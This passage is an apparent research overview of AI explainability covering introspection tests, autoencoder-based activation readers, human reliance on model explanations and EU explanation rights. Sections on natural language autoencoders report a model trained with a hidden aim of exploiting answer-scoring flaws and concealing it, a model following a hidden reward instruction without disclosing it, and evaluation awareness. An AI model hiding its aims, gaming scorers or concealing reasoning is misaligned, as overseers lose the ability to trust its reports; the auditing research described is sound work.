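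*Latent Introspection* (2026) found signs of detection in a smaller Qwen model whose written answers almost always denied an injection. The researchers converted the activations in its middle layers into probabilities for the next word, and found clear signs of the injection that faded in the last layers. When they added to the prompt accurate information about how introspection in AI models might work, the detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The model also carried about 1.05 bits of information about which of nine concepts they had injected. Perfect identification would need 3.17 bits if all nine were equally common. Lederman and Mahowald object that this information might come from the injection making certain words more likely, and not from any recognition of the concept.

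Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, raise a more basic problem with Lindsey's test. "My activations were altered" and "my current state is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials, so correct answers can't show which of them the model responds to. They added a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept, without anyone directly altering its activations. Four open models often reported an injection in these trials too, even when instructed to distinguish between the two cases.

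Singh and colleagues argue that introspection in the strong sense needs both privileged access and a representation of the model's own state, separate from the state itself. They give the example of a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a threshold. The rule would detect injections reliably, and its report would depend causally on the activations, but hardly anyone would call this introspection.

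Some of this disagreement is about what counts as introspection. Lindsey's definition requires an internal representation of the model's state, but the representation need only register that the state is unusual. Lindsey also wrote that the experiments gave only indirect evidence of such a representation. A report that something is unusual could be useful to someone checking whether a model's activations have been tampered with, whatever mechanism produces it. It is much less useful to someone who wants to know why a loan application failed, because the answer depends on the content of the state, which the open models mostly got wrong.

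Outside researchers can't settle how far this applies to the Claude models, because they can't inject anything into them. *Introspection or entropy?* argues that current open models fail the conditions for introspection. Shiller's *LLM Introspection* (4 December 2026) reproduced a year of these experiments on a wide range of models, called the results "fairly messy", and concluded that other factors account for much of the apparent introspection in open models. It is therefore up to researchers with special access to show that their models are different.

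### Self-knowledge without an injection

Injected concepts are artificial, and a model might report its ordinary workings more accurately. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025) tested this possibility with grammar. A language model assigns a probability to every sentence, so researchers can check whether it gives "the keys are here" a higher probability than "the keys is here". They can also ask it which sentence is grammatical. If the model's answers draw on its own probabilities, they should match those probabilities better than they match other models' probabilities.

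The models showed no privileged access to their own knowledge of language. This negative result covers fairly small models and one kind of knowledge, though language is what these models know best. Mahowald worked on both this study and the one with the apples, and their results are compatible, since a network could react to a strange disturbance without having access to its everyday knowledge. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, sets the negative result against studies that did find privileged access and calls the overall evidence mixed.

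*Looking Inward* (2024), the survey's main example on the other side, trained one model on facts about its own behaviour and a second model on the same facts about the first. The first model predicted its own behaviour in new situations better than the second did, which suggests it had access to something that the records of its behaviour did not contain. Singh and colleagues reply that the model could have worked through the hypothetical question as though it were real, and so learned its answer without representing how it reached it.

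Singh and colleagues also rechecked two studies that had labelled examples by a model's activations and asked the model to predict the labels. In one, the prompt made a false claim, such as that Rome is the capital of France, and the labels recorded how strongly the activations favoured the remembered fact, Paris, over that claim. A Llama model with 70 billion weights predicted one set of these labels correctly 46% of the time. A simple classifier given only representations of "France" and "Rome", and none of the model's later activations, got 50%. An outsider could have done just as well as the model, so the original success was no evidence of privileged access.

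### Training models to describe themselves

If models report poorly on themselves by default, training might help. But training needs correct answers to compare the reports with, and nobody has these for an ordinary decision.

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) set the correct answers themselves by training GPT models to choose between options such as flats, holidays and loans according to randomly generated weights. For example, a model might learn to give a flat's natural light twice as much weight as its quiet surroundings. The training examples contained choices but never stated the weights. Because the weights were random, the models could not use common sense to guess them, which rules out Nisbett and Wilson's explanation.

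The models could nevertheless report their weights fairly accurately. Further training on correct reports made them more accurate, including on decisions that the researchers had not trained them to make. This is some of the best evidence for useful self-reports. But Singh and colleagues, like Plunkett's team, note that the models may have stored a description of their preferences during training and repeated it later, without observing any particular decision. A reliable description of its model's general preferences would still be valuable to the bank, but it would not show that the model had followed them for a particular applicant.

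In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe what internal components represent, how changing particular activations affects the output, and which input words influence it. They used the results of existing interpretability methods as the correct answers. Models generally explained their own computations better than other models did, even when the other models were more capable. This is hard to explain unless models have some form of privileged access to their own computations. But a model trained this way also learns to reproduce the mistakes of those methods, such as overstating the influence of a particular word.

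### Breaking activations into parts

Instead of asking the model, researchers can read the activations with a second network. A single activation is hard to label because it usually plays a part in many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to break activations into a few active components that people can try to label. It has a large collection of possible components and tries to rebuild each list of activations from a small number of them:

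$$\hat{h} = b + \sum_i f_i d_i, \qquad \text{loss} = \|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

Each *d*<sub>i</sub> is a component's fixed pattern of numbers, *f*<sub>i</sub> is how active that component is, and *b* is a constant starting point. The first part of the loss penalises a poor copy of *h*, and the second penalises too much activity. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a component most strongly. If all of these texts contain sums whose answers end in 91, researchers might label the component "ends in 91".

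The labels on a sparse autoencoder's components are interpretations and can be wrong. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) adds that the set of components is fixed and has unpredictable gaps. A sparse autoencoder may have separate components for "religion" and "refusal" but none for "this applicant's religion is a reason to refuse", so the reader has to put the sentence together.

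An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in words. Researchers train it on activations from conversations whose content they know. For instance, if a conversation contains an instruction to invent a paradox about quantum mechanics, they can ask the oracle what the other model is about to discuss and check the answer against the instruction.

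The question can bias an oracle's answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift their oracles' scores by ten points in either direction. When they asked one oracle about an exchange on bypassing electronic locks, it confidently gave an explanation about memorable brand names. Their training recipe was simple, so better oracles may make fewer such errors, but asking whether a model was thinking about religion still suggests an answer.

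### Turning activations into text and back

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders in May 2026 to avoid both problems. The method needs no questions and no correct answers. It uses two language models:

1. The verbaliser receives a list of activations from the model under study, inserted where a word would normally go, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
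2. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to produce the original activations.
3. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to a close copy, and adjusts the reconstructor to make better copies from them.

The loss is the average squared distance between the original and the copy:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|h - R(z)\big\|^2, \qquad \text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

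Here *z* is the description, *R* is the reconstructor and *h̄* is the average of the activations. If guessing the average every time gives an error of 1.0 and reconstructing from the descriptions gives 0.3, the descriptions explain 0.7 of the variance. Anthropic's versions explained between 0.6 and 0.8.

Training rewards a verbaliser only if its text helps to rebuild the activations, whereas WT5 learned to imitate human reasons.

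The loss doesn't require the text to be readable, so the text could become a code that only the two networks can use. In some early runs it turned into gibberish while the copies improved. The researchers therefore began by training both networks on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and penalised the verbaliser for straying too far from ordinary text. To check for a code, they reworded the finished descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The copies became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

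### From a rabbit to a mouse

A description can match the activations but be unrelated to what the model writes next. To test the connection, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model completed it with a line ending in "starving rabbit". The verbaliser's description already mentioned a rabbit at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second.

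The researchers then changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, and passed the old and new versions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two results to the model's activations at the end of the first line. The new couplet ended in "ferocious mouse".

The edit worked about half the time. Some completions were strange, such as one about a mouse in the house of a cat. Replacing the activations outright had no effect on this model. The plan for the rhyme may have been spread over several layers or words, while the edit changed only one point.

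The successes may also have a simpler cause, since adding numbers derived from a text full of mice might make any model more likely to write "mouse". A second experiment addresses this objection. The user asked for a random odd number, but a hidden instruction offered a reward for even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting difference to the model's internal numbers at a single token, the model gave odd numbers much more often. The edit did not favour any particular number, so it seems to have changed something that the choice depended on. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

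An edit of this kind could help answer the loan applicant's question. If a description mentioned her religion just before the refusal, that would show at most that the activations contained the information, as they may in any network that has read the application. But if removing religion from the description turned the refusal into an approval, the bank would have evidence that her religion affected the decision.

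Researchers have used these descriptions to find faulty training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions kept mentioning Russian long before the model wrote any, and suggested that it was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

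### Report or guess?

The descriptions also contain invented details. The description of one text about Korean historical records, for example, named a chronicle that the text had not mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such false claims were common and did not become rarer with training. Claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than names or quotations, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words.

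The researchers could count these errors because they had the original text, but nobody can check claims about what the model was planning that way. They therefore treat descriptions as hypotheses and test them by other means. In one case, they rigged a calculator tool to return 492, but the model reported the correct answer, 491. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the sum before using the tool, and a trace based on sparse autoencoder components supported this.

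The verbaliser is a large language model, and can infer things that the activations do not contain. Its early training encourages this, because the summaries it learned from were Claude's guesses about what a language model would be "thinking" at the end of a text. The researchers admit that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness". If a verbaliser identifies the text as a loan application from the activations, it can probably generate plausible thoughts about debt without further information from them.

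Millicent Li, Byron Wallace (a co-author of *Attention is not Explanation*) and colleagues tested earlier methods for this problem in *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (2025). They found that a second model could do well on the usual benchmarks without access to the first model's activations, because the input text was enough. In controlled experiments, the descriptions often reflected information from the describing model rather than from the model under study.

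Those experiments came before natural language autoencoders, whose training ties the text more closely to the activations, but the first problem remains. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably score well on their main evaluations too. The scores show that descriptions become more informative during training, but not that the information is about the model's own processing.

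Deleting claims from a description gives more direct evidence of whether they reflect the activations. If a claim does, the activations reconstructed from the description should be less accurate without it. On average, deleting true claims reduced accuracy more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show which individual claims to trust.

The researchers also changed how likely the model was to conclude that it was taking a test, and checked whether the descriptions changed accordingly. They marked a conversation as positive if at least one of 50 sampled descriptions described it as a test. This happened in 4% of ordinary coding sessions, and in more than 5% of conversations on 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its own text. Making the prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate, and adjusting the relevant activations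 raised or lowered it as expected. These results are hard to explain if the verbaliser's descriptions are only guesses based on the topic. The percentages are useful only for comparison, however. On one evaluation, the model wrote that it was being tested in more conversations than were marked positive.

The last test was an audit of a Claude model that researchers had trained to have a hidden aim. Its training data included invented documents about an Oxford study of flaws in the systems that score models' answers, and the model had learned to exploit those flaws and hide that it did so. AI auditors with a natural language autoencoder could find the cause of this behavior without seeing the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help them.

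But the verbaliser had started as a copy of the model under audit, so its own weights also contained what that model had learned from the invented documents. When a description named the Oxford study, the name could have come from the activations or from the verbaliser's memory. The difference might not matter to an auditor looking for a hidden aim, since either source would reveal something true about the model, but it would matter to someone asking what produced one particular answer. It would help to give the same verbaliser activations from an ordinary model and check whether it still named the study.

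## What do explanations do for the people who receive them?

Suppose the bank shows its loan officers an explanation beside each of the model's recommendations. The officers may like the explanations and say they trust the model more, yet be no better at predicting what it will do, or at accepting its good recommendations and overruling its bad ones. Researchers call this second ability appropriate reliance. It probably matters most to the applicants, but it is hard to measure because someone has to know which recommendations were wrong.

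### Models simple enough to read

Readable models, such as those Rudin recommends, appeal partly because people should be able to notice the models' mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions. The only differences were whether the model used two features or eight and whether people could see its weights.

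People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. But they followed it no more closely than others followed the eight-feature model with hidden weights, even though in the first experiment they said they had slightly more confidence in it. On ordinary apartments, they would have done better to copy its predictions.

The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who could see the model's weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not, even though the weights showed its cause. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. The gap almost disappeared when the researchers added a note that the apartment was unusual. People who saw the weights also did better if they made their own estimate before seeing the model.

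The researchers had invented that apartment. For a less unusual one with two bathrooms, showing people the weights made no clear difference to how far they departed from the model's prediction. So transparency can make people worse at catching mistakes, but these experiments don't show that it usually does. An auditor with an afternoon to study the weights would probably find the problem with how the model treats bathrooms.

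Experts can miss problems too. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists a model that used old census data to predict who earned more than $50,000. Six worked with a generalised additive model, a readable model that adds up a separate curve for each feature. The other five used SHAP to explain a model they could not read. The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise, such as changing the age of one in ten high earners to 38, which produced a spike in the predictions at that age.

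Four of the 11 data scientists noticed something wrong with the ages. Another looked at the spike and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, the participants found 2.5 of the six problems but rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

Eleven people are too few to generalise from, so Kaur and colleagues also surveyed 197 data scientists. Some saw charts with the labels rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These charts lowered their confidence that the model was reasonable, which suggests that they did not accept the charts blindly. But they rated the model about as ready for use as respondents who saw the correct charts did, and few mentioned any suspicion. The survey also gives Rudin some support, because respondents read the additive model's charts more accurately than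 SHAP's.

### Advice that may be wrong

By 2020, many studies had reported that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in the studies they reviewed, the model was much more accurate than the people using it. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% of the time with a model's help, but the model alone scored 87.0%. When the gap is that large, an explanation can improve people's decisions simply by getting them to agree with the model.

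Bansal and colleagues therefore chose examples on which the model was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. For the reviews, most of the explanations were words highlighted by LIME. For the logic questions, they were one or two sentences written by an expert, much like the explanations language models give now.

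On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's answer and its confidence reached 89%. When the words behind the answer were highlighted, accuracy was 88%, a difference that could be due to chance. Explanations brought no clear improvement over confidence alone on any of the three tasks.

On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the model's choice made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. But on the book reviews, people did about 5% better with the explanation when the model was wrong. Most people could recognise those mistakes without help and may have learned to discount the model's advice.

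DARPA, the US defence research agency, sponsored a much larger set of user studies. Gunning and Aha (2019) wrote in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program* that its teams were assessing users' understanding, trust and performance. Turek's 2021 slides on the programme, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, report 12,700 participants, of whom 10,800 did the experiments without supervision.

Turek reported that people preferred systems that explained their decisions, but that explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need them. The effort of interpreting them could also make performance worse. Turek wrote that explanations were more helpful when the model was wrong, which seems to contradict the results for the beer reviews and logic questions, but gave no effect sizes to compare. The findings could both be right, because an explanation can help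 if it exposes the mistake and do harm if it makes a good case for a wrong answer.

Another of the programme's studies shows that predicting a model's answer is different from knowing whether to believe it. Radiologists saw example scans chosen to teach them how a model detected collapsed lungs. They could then predict the model's answer better than they could tell whether the patient had a collapsed lung.

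The programme's results are good evidence that people like explanations, but much weaker evidence about whether explanations help people rely on models appropriately. The slides combine many different systems and tasks, and more trust is an improvement only if the model is trustworthy.

### Reasons written by language models

Two recent experiments tested explanations written in ordinary sentences. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions, along with answers from a fictional model called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with a paragraph of supporting details from ChatGPT, links to sources, both, or neither.

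In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed 125 high-school graduates eight problems each from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The problems were meant to be too hard for the participants to solve, so they had to judge DeepSeek R1's answers largely from the explanations. Half of the answers were wrong. Each person saw only one kind of explanation.

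The table shows how often people accepted the model's answer. The questions differed, so the figures are comparable only within each study.

| Study | What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Kim and colleagues | Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Kim and colleagues | Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
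| Kim and colleagues | Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |
| Palod and colleagues | Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Palod and colleagues | R1's chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Palod and colleagues | Summary of that chain | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Palod and colleagues | Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Palod and colleagues | Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In the study by Kim and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, much as Bansal and colleagues had found. Links to sources worked better because they made people less likely to accept wrong answers, even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7%) than when it was consistent (83.3%), though only three of the explanations were inconsistent.

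Palod and colleagues concluded that chains of thought persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures are more favourable, since people who read R1's chain accepted more right answers and about as many wrong ones. People accepted the fewest wrong answers after reading two-sided arguments, but each percentage comes from only about 100 judgments, so a difference of seven points could easily be due to chance.

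In the clearest result, people said that 83.0% of the one-sided arguments had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with only 56.5% of the chains of thought. Yet a different model had written the arguments after seeing R1's answer, so they could not be a record of how R1 reached it. When people found a chain of thought helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, and 55.8% of their judgments were correct. When they did not find it helpful, 66.7% of their judgments were correct.

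This fits Hase and Bansal's finding that students' ratings of explanations did not predict which ones would help them. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) cites further experiments in which people preferred a system's explanations but performed no better with them. It recommends evaluating readability, preference, correctness and well-calibrated trust separately. To find out whether its explanations help people, a company therefore has to test them on people doing the actual task, and count both the wrong and the right answers those people accept.

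### When the reader knows more than the model

Loan officers often know things that a lending model does not, such as an applicant's remark that she starts a better-paid job next month. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, studied a similar situation with 752 people acting as hiring managers. The participants predicted whether candidates would be hired, first on their own and then after seeing a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

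For the first 20 candidates, the participants and the model both had ratings for education and experience. For the next 20, participants also had a personality rating, the most important of the three, and the researchers told them that the model did not have it.

The extra rating raised people's accuracy by 18.2 percentage points when they saw no reasoning, 16.2 points when they saw a short version of the model's reasoning, and 15.0 points when they saw a longer one. Seeing the reasoning also raised agreement with the model from 77.3% to between 81% and 82%, although people knew that it lacked the most important fact.

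These effects are small, and everyone still benefited from having information the model lacked. The task was also artificial, because a formula determined who should be hired. But the participants had made their own decision before seeing the model's and had a reason to distrust it. Both should have protected them, and the bank's officers may have neither advantage.

### What readers miss in a chain of thought

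An officer who reads the model's reasoning carefully might still miss its faults. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people one moral scenario each, with a picture, a model's verdict and its reasoning. The researchers had put errors in most of the reasoning chains by removing an important step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. They asked each participant whether the reasoning contained an error, then how much they agreed with the verdict and trusted the system.

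| Change to the reasoning | People who reported an error | Trust, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

People's trust in a model fell noticeably when its reasoning contained a contradiction or something invented, so Park and colleagues go too far when they say that people often trust a model because they agree with it, regardless of flaws in its reasoning. Omissions are the bigger problem, because most people missed them and they were the most common fault in the unaltered chains of reasoning that the researchers examined. Rewriting a chain in a confident tone also made people less likely to report an error, but a survey of trust would have missed this effect because people's stated trust in the system did not change.

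The participants could at least check the explanations against the picture and the scenario. An influence not mentioned in the explanations, such as an applicant's religion, would be harder to notice.

People also misjudge how the steps of a chain depend on one another. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) changed the text to measure which steps influenced later ones, then asked people to pick the influential step. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On questions where people largely agreed, the majority's choice was still right only 42% of the time, so most of the errors were not random. People seem to read a chain as they would a person's argument, but the model does not use it that way.

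Readers can still learn something about a model from its explanations. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, both people and language models predicted a model's answers to altered questions better with its explanation than without it. A chain of thought was no more useful for this than an explanation written after the answer.

The size of the benefit depended on the reader. Explanations raised a weaker language model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15, because the stronger model could already predict many of the answers. These models could also decline to guess, so some of the gain may have come from guessing more often. Still, an explanation can improve a reader's predictions even if the reader doesn't know which steps influenced which others.

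### A legal right to an explanation

Unlike these readers, the refused applicant does not have to decide whether to accept the model's answer. If she lives in the European Union, the bank may have a legal duty to explain it to her.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. When a company makes such decisions, Article 15 gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". An explicit right to an explanation of a particular decision appears only in recital 71, which is part of the preamble and guides courts but is not binding.

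The legal scholars Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued from this wording that the GDPR contained no such right, in a 2017 paper called *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation*. On their reading, the bank would only have to describe in general how its system worked, which it could do before the applicant applied. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their rights, including the right to contest a decision. With only a general description of credit scoring, the applicant would not know what to contest.

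The EU Court of Justice came much closer to the second view in February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their personal data to produce the result. The explanation had to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a company says that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer can see.

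In effect, the court asked for a faithful explanation that an ordinary person can follow. A pleasant letter about responsible lending would fail because it would not describe what the system did with the applicant's data.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a second right, which covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including most systems for assessing people's creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it can apply even when a person, such as a loan officer, makes the final decision. The applicant can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide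 this right, so after the court's ruling it matters most for decisions that people make with a model's help.

It is less clear when she can start using it. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, along with most of the duties for high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the act, took effect a few days earlier. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), the amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to credit scoring. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so its date may not have moved. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the delay appears to include the rules that define them. A bank that received a request before December 2027 could argue that the right did not yet apply in practice.

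### Could the model's own account meet these duties?

A language model could easily write the applicant a concise and understandable letter. The harder requirement is to explain what the bank actually did with her data. If the bank copied reasoning like Claude Sonnet 4's, which left out the applicant's religion, into a letter, the letter would be clear but might misstate the principles applied. A reply that the model wrote a week later would be even weaker evidence of what the bank did.

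The court's suggestion about different data is more practical. Suppose the model's explanation is that it would have approved the applicant if her debts had taken 35% of her income. The bank can test that claim by changing the figure and running the application many times, much as Bilodeau and colleagues recommended. If the model then approves her in 95 of 100 runs, the bank can tell her so with some confidence, whether or not the model's original reasoning was faithful. The bank would also need to change details missing from the explanation, such as her religion, because a letter that is accurate about her debts could still leave out discrimination.

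Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, illustrate the difference with an imagined clinic that decides which patients with chest pain should see a heart specialist the same day. One version uses a points system:

$$s = \text{abnormal ECG} + \text{raised troponin} + 0.5 \times \text{aged over 65} - \text{clear non-cardiac cause}$$

Each item is 1 if true and 0 if not, and a patient with at least 2 points gets an urgent appointment. An older patient with an abnormal ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, has 1.5 points. If a blood test then shows raised troponin, a sign of heart damage, the total rises to 2.5, and the staff can see that this result changed the decision.

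In the other version, a doctor asks a chatbot what would happen if only the troponin result were different. The chatbot replies that this depends on the overall picture, which may be sensible medical advice but gives the doctor nothing definite to check. The example is invented, and a hospital, like the bank, could get a firmer answer by changing the result and running the chatbot again. But Pafla and colleagues are right that asking for more text is a poor substitute for being able to change a fact and see what happens.

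The AI Act also requires an explanation of how the model's output was used in the decision, which is information the model usually does not have. If a loan officer made the final decision, only the bank can say whether the officer followed the model's recommendation, checked it or ignored it. A model could draft that part of the letter, but it would need the bank's records.

The bank should also test whether its letters are clear to the people who receive them. It could show draft letters to a group of applicants, ask them what change would have led to approval, and check whether the model approves the application with that change.

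## How did the research communities and their funding change?

Before 2022, most people who studied explanations wanted to help someone use a system, such as a bank's loan officer, or challenge its decisions, such as a refused applicant. Much of the newer research is for engineers and safety researchers, who want to know what a model might do before they release it. The sources of funding also changed, though not always for the reasons the timing suggests.

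### DARPA's programme

DARPA planned its XAI programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. The journalist Paul Voosen put the budget at $70 million in *How AI detectives are cracking open the black box of deep learning*, a 2017 article in *Science*.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017) described two kinds of user. One was an analyst searching huge collections of video and pictures. The system would recommend an item, such as two trucks being loaded, and explain its choice. The analyst would then decide whether to report it. The other was an operator who sends autonomous vehicles on missions. The system would explain its behaviour in a review afterwards, and the operator would decide which tasks to give it next time. Both users are like the loan officer, not the applicant, because they must decide how far to rely on a system that has made no decision about them.

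Universities led seven of the 11 development teams. The other four leaders were the defence contractor Raytheon BBN, Charles River Analytics, the research company PARC and the non-profit institute SRI International. Some teams changed deep networks so that they learned features people could understand, others built models with a more readable structure, and others fitted a surrogate model to a network that nobody could read. A separate team reviewed the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory ran the evaluations.

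The programme also paid for explanations in words, years before chatbots. One of Gunning's slides shows a system that identifies a bird as a downy woodpecker and gives its colouring and the red spot on its head as reasons. This closely resembles the bird captions of Hendricks and colleagues, who included Trevor Darrell and Zeynep Akata, both members of DARPA's Berkeley team. The Berkeley team planned "reflexive" explanations, which come directly from the model, and "rational" ones, which take account of what the user believes. Raytheon BBN's team planned explanations that would give reasons against the answers a model had rejected as well as reasons for the one it chose.

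The programme judged explanations by their effects on users, with "extra credit" for helping users correct the system's errors. None of its measures directly tested whether an explanation matched the model's computation. The closest was a test of simulatability, which measured whether users could predict what the system would do. These measures were reasonable for an agency that cared about its operators' decisions, but a team could score well on them with explanations that were useful and still unfaithful to the model.

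DARPA's case for the programme assumed that the most accurate models were the hardest to explain. Gunning's slides chart this trade-off, from deep learning to decision trees, and describe the explainability scale as "notional". Rudin reprinted a similar DARPA chart in 2019 and called it fictional. If readable models can match opaque ones on loan and bail decisions, as Rudin argued, research on explaining the opaque ones is much less worth funding for those decisions.

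The programme seems to have ended because its planned term was over. Gunning's 2017 schedule already ended in spring 2021, and Gunning and Aha described the programme as a four-year one while it was still running. Its end came after several years of bad results for saliency maps and shortly before ChatGPT appeared, but neither seems to have been the cause.

### Lenders, regulators and European grants

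Other funders cared more about people in the applicant's position. In 2018, FICO ran a contest to explain models that predicted whether borrowers would repay loans secured on their homes. Rudin's team entered a readable model instead of an explanation of an opaque one, and FICO gave it a special award. Lenders can use such research because they have to tell customers why they refused them a loan.

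Fosca Giannotti, a computer scientist in Pisa, won an advanced grant from the European Research Council for a project also called XAI, which began in 2019. These grants pay up to €2.5 million over five years. Giannotti and colleagues had recently developed LORE, a method that explains a decision with a short rule and a list of changes that would have reversed it. For the refused applicant, the list might include reducing her debts to below 35% of her income. The project also planned to study the right to explanation in the GDPR, so the link between the law and the research is clearer here than in most cases.

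The European Union also paid for NL4XAI, a network that trained 11 doctoral researchers to build systems that explain AI in ordinary language. The network began in 2019, before language models were good enough to write such explanations unaided.

Researchers in several other fields worked on related problems:

- **Fairness researchers** started a workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning in 2014, and it led to a conference of its own in 2018. They wanted to know whether a system discriminated and how someone could challenge it.
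- **Human-computer interaction researchers** ran many of the experiments on how people use explanations. Their subjects were users, so they could find an explanation harmful even if it described the model accurately.
- **Language-processing researchers** studied what networks had learned about grammar and meaning, and argued over attention weights. In 2018, some of them started BlackboxNLP, an annual workshop on what happens inside language-processing networks.

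Companies were already involved in explainability research. Microsoft Research employed some of the people behind the apartment-price experiments, and Google employed others who worked on saliency maps. Later, different teams within companies did the work, and for different reasons, so the change was not simply a move from universities to companies.

### Two meanings of "mechanistic"

A separate group of researchers formed around Chris Olah, who coined the term "mechanistic interpretability". He studied the internal parts of image networks at Google and OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic. Many who took up this work came from AI safety, the effort to stop advanced AI from causing serious harm. They worried that a capable model might hide its aims, which would make its answers, and perhaps its stated reasons, poor evidence of what it was trying to do.

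Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, traced how this group developed alongside the older community of language-processing researchers. They found four uses of the word "mechanistic":

1. In its narrow technical sense, the research must make a claim about what causes a model's behaviour.
2. In its broad technical sense, the research may examine a model's internals in any way.
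3. In its narrow cultural sense, the research comes from the community that grew up around Olah's work and AI safety.
4. In its broad cultural sense, the word covers interpretability research in general.

A linguist who edits a network's activations to find out how it tells singular from plural is doing mechanistic work in the first sense, but not in the third if the linguist has never been involved in AI safety. Work by a member of the safety community can be mechanistic in only the third sense, for example if it labels some components of a network without testing whether they affect its behaviour.

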